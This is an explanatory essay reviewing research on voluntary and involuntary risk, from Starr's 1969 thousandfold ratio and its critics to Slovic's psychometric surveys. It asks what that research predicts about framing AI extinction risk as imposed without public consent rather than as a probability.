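# Voluntary and involuntary risk: what risk perception research predicts about describing AI risk as imposed without consent

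## What is an involuntary risk, and what are the two ways of describing AI risk?

A voluntary risk is one that people choose to take, such as breaking a leg while skiing, and an involuntary risk is one they do not choose, such as any harm from the preservatives in packaged food. Researchers who study risk perception, meaning how ordinary people judge hazards, have argued about this distinction since 1969, when the American engineer Chauncey Starr compared accident statistics with the benefits of various activities. He concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly a thousand times greater than involuntary ones. The psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein later surveyed people directly and found that many other things also mattered, including how much dread a hazard arouses and how new it is.

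The distinction now appears in arguments about artificial intelligence. Some people who build AI systems believe the technology could kill everyone, and they often express that danger as a probability. Some of their critics say instead that a few companies are exposing all of humanity to a danger nobody agreed to. If the danger is the same in both messages, does saying that nobody agreed to it change how people react?

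### Choice and control

Skiing and food preservatives differ in almost everything, including the kind of injury, how soon it comes, and whether the victim can see it coming. A closer comparison appears in Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a list of things that make people more or less afraid of a hazard, which Slovic reviewed before publication. According to the list, people are much more afraid when the driver in the next car is using a phone than when they use one while driving themselves, even though the phone and the road are the same.

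Even this pair differs in two ways, though. Drivers who use their own phones have chosen the risk, and they can put the phone down when traffic gets heavy. They didn't choose the risk from a stranger's phone in the next lane, and they can't put that phone down. So the extra fear might come from the lack of choice or from the lack of control, where control means how far an exposed person can avoid harm by skill or care. Nieman Reports lists the two as separate factors, and a person can have one without the other. An airline passenger chooses to fly but cannot steer the plane. A commuter whose town has no bus may have little real choice about driving to work but does control the car. The skier has both choice and control, and the person eating preservatives without knowing it has neither.

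Choice is also a matter of degree, so it helps to treat "voluntary" and "involuntary" as the ends of a scale, with most hazards somewhere between them. A shopper could read the label and buy fresh food, which takes some extra money and time. A family living beside a chemical plant could move, but that would take much more of both. Whether the family's risk counts as involuntary depends on how hard a risk must be to avoid before people stop calling it a choice, and nobody has a precise answer to that.

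Two other uses of the word "control" can cause confusion. Nieman Reports uses it to include the feeling of taking part in a process, such as by voting or speaking at a public hearing on risk policy. That is closer to consent than to steering, since a vote gives a citizen a say over whether the hazard exists but not the skill to avoid it. In debates about AI, "loss of control" usually means that an AI company can no longer direct or stop its own system. A company could have excellent control in that sense even if the people exposed to its products had no control over the risk.

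### Four reactions that a message might change

"How people react" is vague, which matters because a message could change one reaction without changing the others. Suppose a reader learns that an AI researcher puts the chance of human extinction at 10%.

The first reaction is the probability that the reader gives to the harm, which may or may not match the number they read. The second is perceived risk, or how risky the reader says AI is, perhaps on a scale from 0 to 100. The two can differ. For example, a person can know that car crashes kill far more people every year than nuclear power does and still call nuclear power riskier.

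The third reaction concerns acceptable risk, the level at which people would ask for no further safety measures. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, phrased the question as "How safe is safe enough?" A few people have given a number for AI. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) describes a proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that each person name a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of AI wiping out humanity that the person would accept. Aaronson put his own at 2%, reasoning that many other things threaten humanity and that AI might save it from some of them. Häggström declines to name his own figure, but judges the present risk to be in the double-digit percentages and well above his limit.

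Häggström points out that such a limit also needs a unit. Someone who accepts a 2% chance of extinction from one new model would presumably accept it again from the next model, and from each rival company's models. If the chances are independent, 35 releases at 2% each give a 51% chance of extinction.

The last reaction is the policy the reader wants. People who agree on the probability and the acceptable level of risk can still want different policies. One may want a ban, while another may fear that a ban would let a foreign rival take the lead. That concern matters to President Trump, who has encouraged rapid development to keep the United States ahead of China.

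These distinctions matter especially for consent. Telling readers that nobody agreed to a danger doesn't tell them how likely it is. A reader could keep the same estimate of its probability and still become willing to accept less risk, or start to want a law.

Researchers study what risks people will accept in two ways. They infer revealed preferences from what people or societies have done, such as the accident rates a country lives with year after year. Expressed preferences are what people state in surveys or experiments. Human extinction has no accident record, so evidence about how much of this risk people will accept has to come mostly from expressed preferences.

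### The probability frame

A probability frame is a message that states the danger as a chance. The most widely read examples so far date from September 2026. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that AI's own builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Coxon gave no percentage, but a colleague did in a reply, which Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reprinted. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), agreed with Coxon and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger also wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

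That week, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collected several similar estimates that other well-known figures had given earlier. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These figures measure different things, though reports often list them together as if they didn't. Hubinger's covers ten years, and Amodei's covers any very bad outcome, which may or may not include everyone's death.

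AI researchers call such a number a "p(doom)". Axios observed that a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand inside an AI laboratory for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent, but sounds quite different outside. It argued that almost nobody would tolerate that level of risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing did not know how to make it safe.

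That comparison works as an argument about the size of the risk, but the three hazards differ in how far people choose them. The passenger can refuse to board and the patient can usually refuse the drug, while the reactor's neighbours can avoid the risk only by moving house. If research on voluntary risk is right, people should be readiest to tolerate the plane and the drug, yet most would still refuse both at 10%. Nobody could opt out of the risk from an AI that could kill everyone. The article does not make this point, since its comparison needs only the 10% figure.

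### The consent frame

A consent frame is a message that says AI developers expose people to a danger they have not agreed to. Häggström opens his paper with perhaps the most fully worked example. A taxi driver, held up by a rising bridge, asks the family in the back seat whether he should try to jump the gap. Success would save five minutes, but there is a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The family says no. Häggström contrasts the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5 in August 2025. Unlike the driver, Häggström writes, Altman had "asked very few or perhaps none of his eight billion fellow human beings".

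The taxi story makes an argument about consent, but Häggström names two other differences between the cases. Nobody has a reliable probability for the AI disaster, and the stakes are far greater on both sides, since the product would be much more useful and eight billion lives could be lost. He thinks all three differences count in favour of restraint, so a reader persuaded by the taxi story might be responding to any of them.

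Häggström also admits that it is hard to say what consent would be. Medicine has a settled idea of informed consent, in which each patient can refuse. Applying that rule to a technology that affects everyone would give every person on earth a veto, and hardly any large project could go ahead. Without the veto, some people bear the risk against their will, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has argued that this should not be called "informed consent". Häggström answers that the companies need collective consent, which would require elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand the subject. As of August 2025, he wrote, "we have none of this". He adds that going ahead without such consent looks like an injustice even if the technology works and no catastrophe follows, because it would still transform work and society.

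A much better-known text also separates danger from consent. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only when scientists broadly agreed that the work would be "done safely and controllably" and the project had "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed the statement when the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, described it in its newsletter. Because both conditions are required, a superintelligence that every scientist thought safe would still have to wait for public buy-in. "Buy-in" is a looser word than consent, since it could mean only favourable opinion polls. The institute's press release suggests this looser meaning, because in it Hardin (2026) wrote that superintelligence "sorely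 lacks" public buy-in and cited a poll as the evidence.

The plainest wording is in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026), an essay by Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of the AI industry. The magazine Truthdig published it four days before Coxon resigned. Its summary line describes AI companies as "unilaterally deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the consent of the people" and gives no figure for the danger.

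Four American nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business on November 12, 2026, asking a California court to stop them from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Associated Press). The plaintiffs are objecting to a risk that others have imposed, but the introduction to their complaint mostly uses the probability frame. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens by arguing from the size of the danger and the companies' inability to contain it. It cites the "intolerably high odds" that the companies themselves give for disaster, including Amodei's 25%, and says that they have "no reliable method to control their AI systems". According to Swenson, the legal claims are that the companies endanger public health and interfere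 with the use of property such as computer systems.

Some of the most quotable lines combine elements of both frames. Coxon also wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" (Fortune, 2026). In February 2026, Fortune had quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who faulted governments for letting private entities "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". Gambling implies a chance of loss, and Russian roulette suggests odds of one in six. Both phrases also identify who is taking the gamble and whose lives are at stake. Players of ordinary Russian roulette choose to risk their own lives, but in Russell's version the private entities impose the risk on everyone else.

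This mixing makes it hard to tell from public statements how mentioning consent affects readers by itself. Hubinger's post gives a number, and Torres's line mentions consent instead. The speakers also differ, since Hubinger works for an AI company and Torres attacks the industry. If readers reacted more strongly to Torres, any of those differences could explain it. A fair comparison would give two groups the same estimate of the same harm from the same speaker, and tell only one group that nobody had agreed to the risk.

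## What did Starr find in 1969, and does the thousandfold figure hold up?

Starr worked from revealed preferences alone. In 1969 he was dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, and he wanted to know how much society was willing to pay for safety. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, he reasoned that society had reached acceptable balances between technology's benefits and harms by trial, error and correction. If so, an analyst can recover those balances from historical records. The only harm he examined was accidental death.

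Starr's article came out in *Science*, and people cited it for years. More than a decade later, the physicist Alvin Weinberg was still calling it Starr's "famous paper" in an essay that Kunreuther reprinted in *Risk* (1982). The article's best-known result is the thousandfold ratio.

### How Starr reached the ratio

Starr's argument needs two assumptions, which *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) quotes from his article. The first is that national accident records are good enough to show consistent patterns in the deaths associated with public use of technology. The second is that the preferences people revealed in the past last long enough to predict what they will accept in future.

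Starr measured risk as deaths per person per hour of exposure to a hazard. He measured benefit in dollars per person per year. For a voluntary activity, he used the amount an average participant spends on it, since people presumably get at least that much out of it. For an involuntary one, he estimated how much it adds to a person's income. He classed hunting, skiing, smoking and private flying as voluntary, and motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards as involuntary.

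Each activity then became a point on a graph, with benefit along the bottom and risk up the side, both on logarithmic scales. Starr drew one curve for the voluntary activities and another for the involuntary ones, and reported three results:

- The voluntary curve lies about three orders of magnitude above the involuntary one. If people put up with one death per million hours from something they choose, they put up with about one death per billion hours from something imposed on them that is worth the same amount.
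- Accepted risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so an activity worth twice as much can be eight times as deadly. Starr saw this pattern in both curves and also in miners' wages.
- The death rate from disease seems to work as a "psychological yardstick" against which people judge whether other risks are acceptable.

The ratio of 1,000 depends on the cube law, which people who quote the ratio rarely mention. Suppose the accepted voluntary risk is $aB^m$ and the accepted involuntary risk is $cB^n$, where $B$ is the benefit and the other letters are constants. Dividing the first by the second gives $(a/c)B^{m-n}$. If both exponents are 3, $B$ drops out and the ratio is the same for every activity, whether it is worth $300 a year or $3,000. On logarithmic axes, the two curves are then parallel lines. If the exponents differ, the ratio changes with the benefit, and no single figure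 applies to all activities.

### Fitting the curves again

Harry Otway worked in Austria on a joint risk project of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis. He and Cohen thought Starr's results were surprisingly neat, given how many things influence an accident rate. So they used a computer to find the power of the benefit that best fitted each set of Starr's data points.

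For the voluntary activities, the best-fitting exponent was 1.8. The involuntary curve had weaker support. It rested on four points, and Starr had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily along the benefit axis because he had assigned it no benefit. Otway and Cohen left that point out and fitted the other three, which gave roughly a sixth power.

With exponents of 1.8 and 6, the ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk is proportional to $B^{-4.2}$. Each doubling of the benefit divides this ratio by $2^{4.2}$, or about 18. As an illustration, if the ratio were 1,000 for activities worth $500 a year to each person, the fitted exponents would imply the following ratios at higher benefits, all within the range of Starr's graph.

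| Benefit per person per year | Accepted voluntary risk divided by accepted involuntary risk |
|---|---|
| $500 | 1,000 |
| $1,000 | 54 |
| $2,000 | 3 |
| $4,000 | 0.16 |

The curves cross somewhere above $2,000. At $4,000, people would accept about six times *more* risk from the involuntary activity than from the voluntary one.

These fits don't show that people prefer imposed risks once the benefits are large enough. A power curve has two adjustable numbers, so almost any three points will give some exponent, and moving one point can change it a great deal. Otway and Cohen say that the data do not justify fitted curves and that they fitted them only to test the cube law impartially. The sixth power is no more trustworthy than the cube. But Starr needed the two exponents to be equal, and his data give no reason to think that they are.

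The positions of the points are doubtful too. To value electricity, Starr estimated how much national output would fall without it. Energy use and output tend to rise together, and he assumed that 35% of the energy used in the United States went into generating electricity. On that basis he credited electricity with about $1,000 per person per year, almost a quarter of national output per person. Otway and Cohen suggest using the industry's gross product instead. In official statistics, electricity, gas and sanitary services together had a gross product of $25 billion. Even if all of that is credited to electricity, it comes to only about $100 per person. They don't claim that either figure is correct.

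Under the cube law, an activity with a tenth of the benefit should carry a thousandth of the risk, so a tenfold disagreement about a benefit becomes a thousandfold disagreement about the risk. If electricity sits 1,000 times below the voluntary curve when valued at $1,000, revaluing it at $100 without moving the curve closes the gap entirely. The $100 figure is arguably better for this comparison because it is closer to what people pay for electricity, and Starr valued hunting and skiing by what people pay for them.

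Starr's sorting of activities raises another problem. Motor vehicles and commercial aviation supply two of the three usable points on the involuntary curve, yet most airline passengers choose to fly, and many drivers could travel some other way. Starr recognised that these cases were awkward, and wrote that private flying, commercial aviation and motor travel "deserve special comment". Reclassifying cars and airliners as voluntary would leave electricity as the only involuntary activity with a measured benefit, and one point is not enough to determine a curve.

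### Miners' wages

The cube law might still be true if the mining evidence were strong. Starr noticed that accident rates among miners rose roughly with the cube of the hourly wage, as though employers had to pay more for more dangerous work.

But a wage mostly pays for work, and even a perfectly safe job pays one. Otway and Cohen put the basic wage in soft-coal mining at about $2.00 an hour in 1967. They subtracted it from the wages on Starr's graph and compared accident rates with what remained. The relation was then essentially a straight line instead of a cube law.

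The same accident records can fit both formulas. A miner who earns $4.50 an hour would face 5.8 times the risk of one who earns $2.50 if risk rises with the cube of the total wage, and 5 times the risk if it rises in proportion to the part of the wage above $2.00. The records would have to be very precise to show which formula is right, and the choice determines whether doubling the reward goes with eight times the risk or only twice.

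I would not put much weight on the straight line either, and neither do its makers.

In the handbooks on wage-setting that Otway and Cohen consulted, the allowance for hazard was at most 10% of total pay. For a miner earning $4.00 an hour, that is 40 cents, far less than the $2.00 left after the subtraction. Larger coal mines also tended to pay more than smaller ones and have fewer accidents, which is the opposite of what danger pay would produce. Connolly and Mazur added other kinds of mining and more American states to the data and concluded that inferring a cube law, "or any relationship", did not appear justified.

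Wages can show how much extra pay miners require to accept danger only if the miners have a fair idea of the danger and could take another job. Research on dangerous occupations gives some reason to doubt the first condition. In Kunreuther's volume, Barry Turner describes studies of miners, deep-sea fishermen and steel erectors, and reports that these groups often deny fear among themselves. Miners teach newcomers more about slips and falls than about misfired explosions, and they are stoic and fatalistic about fires and large cave-ins. People who cope with the worst dangers by not dwelling on them are unlikely to bargain for higher pay to face them.

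### Disease as a yardstick

Starr's evidence for the disease yardstick came partly from the history of the car. Over the first six decades of the twentieth century, the share of Americans who travelled by car rose, while the risk of doing so fell and then levelled off slightly below the risk of death from disease. Almost everyone was travelling by car by then, so Starr thought this level probably reflected society's true judgement of how much risk was acceptable. Assuming that society expected some long-range benefit from the Vietnam War, he also found the war's risk "not substantially different" from the average risk from disease.

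Otway and Cohen suggest that people may have bought cars when they could afford them and paid little attention to the death rate. Disposable income grew about fourfold after inflation in the period when participation grew about sevenfold. They also note that Starr never claimed to have shown cause and effect. The war is a strange case for a different reason. Disease mostly kills old people and war mostly kills young ones, so a 20-year-old soldier whose risk equals the average risk from disease is in far more danger than he would be at home.

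Weinberg later suggested something similar for radiation. He thought regulators could treat an exposure as acceptable if it was small compared with natural background radiation. He acknowledged that this assumes the background is itself acceptable, however dangerous it may be. Starr's yardstick requires the same assumption about disease. Yet people have never been able to decline either risk, and they spend enormous sums on medicine to reduce the risk from disease.

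### Do accident rates show what people accept?

Better data would have solved some of these problems, but not all. Starr wanted to know how much risk people were willing to accept, and even perfectly recorded death rates don't measure that.

People may not know the risk they are taking. Otway and Cohen point out that the records contain actual deaths and nothing about how dangerous an activity seemed at the time. Actual and perceived danger can differ widely. Kunreuther reports that fewer than 20% of people in private vehicles in the United States wore seat belts around 1980, although every car had them. Laboratory studies suggested that this was partly because people thought an accident too unlikely to worry about. Kunreuther suggests that smokers, too, may know that cigarettes are harmful and still feel that nothing will happen to them. If so, the death rate from smoking, one of Starr's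 voluntary activities, overstates the risk smokers knowingly accept.

They may also have no good alternative. *The Status of Risk-Benefit Analysis* (Van Horn and Wilson, 1976) gives the example of people who live on flood plains. Some misjudge the chance of a flood, while others understand it but stay because they have jobs or family nearby. Statistics on flood deaths don't distinguish between the two groups, so an analyst who used them to measure acceptance would be wrong about both, for different reasons.

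The geneticist Joshua Lederberg used his own case to make the point about alternatives in a newspaper column published a few months after Starr's article. He wrote that he could bring his risk from ordinary electricity below the average by paying for safe wiring, looking after his appliances and teaching his family to be careful. The money and effort he spends on these precautions indicate how much he values safety. But he could not buy extra safety from a nuclear accident, and he wrote of escaping the risk altogether, "I am not sure where I could emigrate".

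Lederberg worried about people turning accident rates into safety standards. Starr had counted four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt conventional power station. If society has accepted that rate, and a nuclear accident would cause ten fatal cancers, a reactor could have such an accident every two and a half years and still meet the standard. Lederberg called this hypothetical and hoped it was not the considered position of nuclear safety analysts. He also objected that scientists could not yet tell whether the fallout would cause five cancers or 500, and that the calculation left out genetic damage and injury to unborn children.

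Starr saw his work as a description of the balance that society had reached in the past, not as a standard or an argument for nuclear power. He considered counting deaths a first step towards a fuller analysis that would include disability and other losses. That answers the charge of advocacy, but the difficulty about acceptance remains, because even a description of the past has to distinguish between the risks that people accepted and those they were stuck with. Death rates can't show that difference, since a town that welcomed a power station could have the same death rate as a town that fought one and lost.

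Lederberg raised two more problems in a short private note, *Note on Starr's analysis*. One was "thrill values". If some of the pleasure of a dangerous sport comes from the danger, then the risk is partly a benefit, and the sport is weak evidence of how much danger people would accept in return for something else. The other was how to define an activity. An analyst who wants the death rate from knives could reasonably lump all knives together or classify them by length and sharpness, and the answers could be very different. The same applies to hunting or private flying, where a broad category can combine very careful people with very reckless ones.

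Starr measures risk in deaths per hour of exposure, an average that does not reflect whether people die one at a time or all at once. This limitation matters more for large disasters. Van Horn and Wilson imagine an accident that kills 4 billion people, roughly the world's population in 1976, once in 10,000 years. That averages 400,000 deaths a year, which they compare to the toll from smoking. They consider the accident clearly worse, because society could never recover from it. They also cite an analysis of American accidents between 1956 and 1970 by Slesin and Ferreira, who concluded that an accident's social impact grows with the cube of the number killed. On that formula, one accident that kills 100 people has as much impact as a thousand accidents that kill ten each. This is another cube law inferred from accident records, so it deserves some of the same suspicion, but the general point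 that one catastrophe is worse than the same number of deaths spread out does not depend on the exact exponent.

The last assumption is that the past predicts the future. Otway and Cohen doubted this because technology was changing society so quickly. They also noted that people made their past decisions with imperfect information, and might decide differently with better information even if nothing else changed. Smokers in 1970, for example, knew more about the risks of smoking than smokers in 1930 did.

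### What is left of the thousandfold figure

Starr was more careful with his figures than many of the people who quoted him. He hedged with "appears" and "the indications are", and he called the three results "interesting points", although the 1969 article listed them under the heading "Conclusions". He also warned that authorities or dogma can influence which involuntary risks the public accepts, so the involuntary curve may not reflect only what people want. Otway and Cohen acknowledge his caveats and direct much of their criticism at later writers, some of whom seemed to regard the formulas as "quasi-laws" of human behaviour. Starr commented on an early draft of their memorandum, by which time he had repeated the three points, in somewhat different words, in papers of 1971 and 1974.

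Otway and Cohen concluded that the results were far too sensitive to the assumptions used, and that simple mathematical laws connecting risk and benefit probably do not exist. Although they called the size of the ratio speculative, they did not reject the idea behind it. They thought that personal control over the outcome and the possibility of avoiding exposure were both important in whether people accept a risk.

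People take up some pastimes that are far more dangerous per hour than the electricity supply, and it is plausible that choice is part of the reason. But the accident records can't show how large a part it plays, or whether the lack of choice matters in itself or because of the things that usually come with it.

Starr's data therefore don't justify using 1,000 as a conversion factor. For example, we can't take Aaronson's limit of a 2% chance of extinction, divide it by 1,000 because nobody agreed to the risk, and conclude that the public's real limit is 0.002%, or one in 50,000. The multiplier is unreliable even for the activities Starr studied, which kill people in small numbers and have benefits that an analyst can at least try to price.

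A better test of the qualitative claim would be to ask people what they think of each risk and how much they feel they have chosen it. Psychologists began doing this in the 1970s and, according to The Pump Handle (2013), did so largely in response to Starr.

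## What did Slovic and his colleagues find when they asked people directly?

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two co-authors published *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, which addressed Starr's question with a questionnaire instead of accident records. The 76 respondents were Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands. The researchers described this branch as liberal and environmentally minded, so the group was not a cross-section of Americans. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study with a more varied sample, matching the original wording as closely as they could and reporting many of the old figures alongside the new ones.

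### The questionnaire

The participants judged 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, food colouring, surgery, police work, handguns and nuclear power. Some judged only the benefit of each to society, while others judged only the risk of dying from it, including indirect risks such as those to miners who dig coal for power stations. Each person put the 30 in order, gave the lowest a score of 10, and scored the rest in proportion, so an activity with a risk score of 50 should seem five times as risky as the lowest. The researchers told them that this was "a difficult, if not impossible, task", and compared it to voting on laws about nuclear power or handguns.

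Everyone then said whether the present risk of each activity was too high, acceptable, or lower than it needed to be. Anyone who answered "too high" also said how many times safer the activity would have to become. "Acceptable" had a precise meaning here: more safety would not be worth the cost of restricting or changing the activity. The researchers used the answers to calculate an acceptable level of risk:

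$$\text{acceptable risk} = \frac{\text{perceived risk}}{\text{how many times safer it should be}}$$

In the 2013 data, for example, motor vehicles had a perceived risk of 50, and the people who had judged risk wanted them 7.9 times safer on average. Dividing 50 by 7.9 gives an acceptable risk of 6.3. An answer of "acceptable" counts as 1, and an answer that the activity could be riskier counts as a fraction below 1.

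Half of all the judgements in 1978 were that the activity should be safer, 40% were that its risk was acceptable, and 10% were that the risk could be higher. This casts some doubt on Starr's method, which infers acceptable risk from the risks people live with, because people often judged those risks to be too high.

In the last part, participants rated each activity on nine seven-point scales. One measured voluntariness ("whether you think people take on the potential risks voluntarily"), and a separate one measured control. The others covered whether harm is immediate or delayed, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, how new it is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, how much people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

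On the voluntariness scale, people can rate a risk as involuntary because a company put it in their food, or because they are ill and have no better option. The scale does not measure who imposed the risk or whether they had any right to. In 2013 surgery and food preservatives got the same average rating, 3.99, where 7 is fully involuntary, although most surgical patients have signed a consent form and hardly anyone has signed one for preservatives.

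### What happened to Starr's double standard

A correlation measures how closely two sets of ratings follow each other, from -1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1 (they rise together perfectly). In the 1978 study, the perceived risk of an activity was only weakly related to its perceived benefit. Acceptable risk did rise with benefit, as Starr would have expected, but the correlation was only 0.42 among people who had judged risk and 0.31 among those who had judged benefit. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two ratings have in common, so benefit accounted for about 10% to 18% of the differences in acceptable risk.

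Starr had also said that people hold voluntary and involuntary risks to different standards. The surveys partly supported him. Summarizing this study and several later ones, Slovic and colleagues wrote that familiarity, control, catastrophic potential, fairness and knowledge also seemed to affect how much risk people would accept for a given benefit.

It's hard to say how much each of these characteristics matters, because they overlap. People tend to rate the risks they choose as familiar and controllable too. If they accept more risk from skiing than from pesticides, any of those differences could be the reason. The researchers used a statistical technique called factor analysis to describe the overlap.

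### Factor analysis with four activities

Here are average ratings from Fox-Glassman and Weber's data for four of the activities on four of the scales. A 7 means fully delayed, unknown, dreaded or fatal.

| Activity | Harm is delayed | Unknown to those exposed | Dreaded | Likely to be fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food colouring | 5.65 | 5.04 | 2.06 | 2.60 |
| Skiing | 2.12 | 1.90 | 2.24 | 3.83 |
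| Handguns | 1.80 | 1.78 | 4.36 | 5.53 |
| Nuclear power | 4.39 | 3.59 | 5.28 | 5.71 |

The first two columns rise and fall together. So do the last two, but in a different pattern. You could therefore replace the four numbers in each row with two, one for how obscure and slow the danger is and one for how frightening and deadly it is, and lose very little information. Factor analysis does this for any number of scales by finding a few underlying scores, called factors, that reproduce as much of the pattern as possible. The researchers then look at which scales correlate with each factor and choose a name for it.

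A factor loading is a number from -1 to 1 that shows how closely a scale follows a factor. Suppose "delayed" loads 0.9 on the first factor and 0 on the second, and "unknown" loads 0.8 and 0. Multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding the products gives the correlation that the factors imply between the two scales, $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0 \times 0 = 0.72$. If "fatal" loads 0 and 0.9, its implied correlation with "delayed" is 0. A scale that loads 0.6 on both factors would correlate moderately with all three.

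In the 1978 study, two factors accounted for 80% of the variation in the nine scales. The researchers called the first "technological risk" and the second "severity". In later work these became "unknown risk" and "dread risk", although the scales in each changed somewhat.

### Choice and perceived risk in 1978

Involuntary activities hardly seemed more dangerous to people than voluntary ones, contrary to what Starr's work might have suggested. The correlation between involuntariness and perceived risk was 0.08, so the two shared less than 1% of their variation. Control (-0.04) and newness (0.05) were also nearly unrelated to perceived risk. Of the nine scales, only dread and the likelihood of death had a clear relationship with it. The correlation for dread was 0.64, and the one for likelihood of death was about as strong.

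Similarly, involuntariness loaded 0.89 on the technological factor and 0.03 on the severity factor. The activities people rated as involuntary were mostly new and poorly understood, and they were not especially likely to be fatal when something went wrong. For example, food preservatives are hard to avoid but seem mild, while people choose to ride motorcycles knowing they could die.

Starr made a claim about the risks people accept, while these figures measure how risky things seem, so they don't directly contradict him. A person can think pesticides are less dangerous than mountain climbing and still object more to the pesticides. But the figures do rule out one simple explanation of the double standard, that people reject imposed risks because they overestimate them.

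### Eighty-one hazards and the dread factor

In *Perception of risk* (*Science*, 1987), Slovic described a much larger version of the exercise, with 81 hazards and 18 characteristics. The ratings again reduced mainly to two factors. The unknown factor grouped risks that are unobservable, new, delayed, and poorly understood by science and by the people exposed. The dread factor grouped uncontrollability, catastrophe, fatal consequences, the feeling of dread itself, and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits, and it now included involuntariness as well.

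Between the two studies, the same word moved from one factor to the other, partly because a factor depends on which scales the researchers include. The longer list added scales such as unfairness and danger to future generations, and people tend to see a threat to future generations as catastrophic too. With more scales of that kind, the dread factor took in things that the 1978 severity factor, which mostly tracked fatality, had left out.

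The dread factor best predicted what lay people thought about a hazard. Slovic and colleagues reported in their review that the higher a hazard scored on this factor, the riskier people judged it to be, the more they wanted the risk reduced, and the more they wanted strict regulation to reduce it. These relationships changed little when the researchers used a different list of hazards. They found much the same factors after splitting nuclear power into separate hazards such as uranium mining, reactor accidents and the transport of radioactive waste. Some studies also found a third factor, which reflected the number of people exposed.

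Dread scores predict the demand for regulation, but this does not establish that making a hazard less voluntary, and changing nothing else, would increase that demand. A dread score combines many ratings, and a hazard can score high while being fairly voluntary. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants rated flying as more voluntary than not, yet commercial aviation ranked second out of 30 hazards on their dread factor, behind only nuclear power.

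Slovic and colleagues suggested that the unknown factor matters because people treat an accident partly as information about future trouble. On this view, people learn little about trains from a crash, but a small accident in a poorly understood technology may be a sign of worse to come. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor killed nobody immediately, and scientists expected few if any later cancer deaths, yet it greatly changed the American nuclear industry.

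Such studies are limited because people can only rate the characteristics that a researcher thought to ask about. The psychologists Johnson and Tversky instead asked people how similar 18 hazards, including diseases and crimes, were to one another. People judged homicide to be similar to war and terrorism, although its ratings on the usual characteristics were very different from theirs. Slovic and colleagues accepted that there was "no universal cognitive map" of risk.

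Harry Otway, who had earlier refitted Starr's curves, raised a more hostile objection in 1982 with a co-author named Thomas. They argued that the disputes in which people used this research were really about whether the institutions making the decisions were legitimate, and who got the hazards and who got the benefits. Slovic and colleagues replied that knowing how people think about risk helps policymakers even if it can't settle every question, and that such research can challenge political assumptions as well as support them. That seems a fair defence of doing the research, but Otway and Thomas had a point about the questionnaires. Of the nine original scales, the closest to a question about legitimacy is the one on voluntariness, where people rated surgery level with food preservatives.

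### How experts judged the same hazards

Slovic's group also asked students, members of an Oregon organisation called the Active Club, and risk experts to rate the 30 activities. *Rating the Risks* compares all four groups. The League members and the students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30, and the Active Club ranked it eighth. The experts thought it much less risky than the lay groups did. They also ranked police work and mountain climbing lower than the lay groups did, and surgery, swimming, X-rays and non-nuclear electric power higher.

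For 25 of the activities, the researchers could find technical estimates of annual deaths. The experts' judgements of risk followed these estimates so closely that they seem to have taken "risk" to mean annual deaths. Lay people's judgements correlated only moderately with the estimates.

Not knowing the numbers explains at most part of why lay people rate risks differently from experts. When researchers asked lay people to estimate annual deaths, their estimates were somewhat like the technical ones. But their ratings of "risk" differed from both their own and the experts' estimates of deaths, so they were evidently considering something besides the number of deaths in an average year.

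Much of the rest of nuclear power's risk rating came from the possibility of disaster. The researchers asked people how many times more deaths there would be in an especially bad year. Almost 40% of respondents gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in such a year, and over a quarter gave answers that implied more than 100,000. The official Reactor Safety Study had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against its happening in a given year. The official figure leaves out later cancer deaths, but including them wouldn't obviously close a gap this large. Few of the other activities have much potential for disaster, so it can't explain the lay ratings in general.

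Across all 30, the researchers could predict the League members' and students' risk judgements almost perfectly from four things: dread, the likelihood that a mishap is fatal, and people's own estimates of deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one. Voluntariness was not one of the four, and adding it could hardly have improved the prediction.

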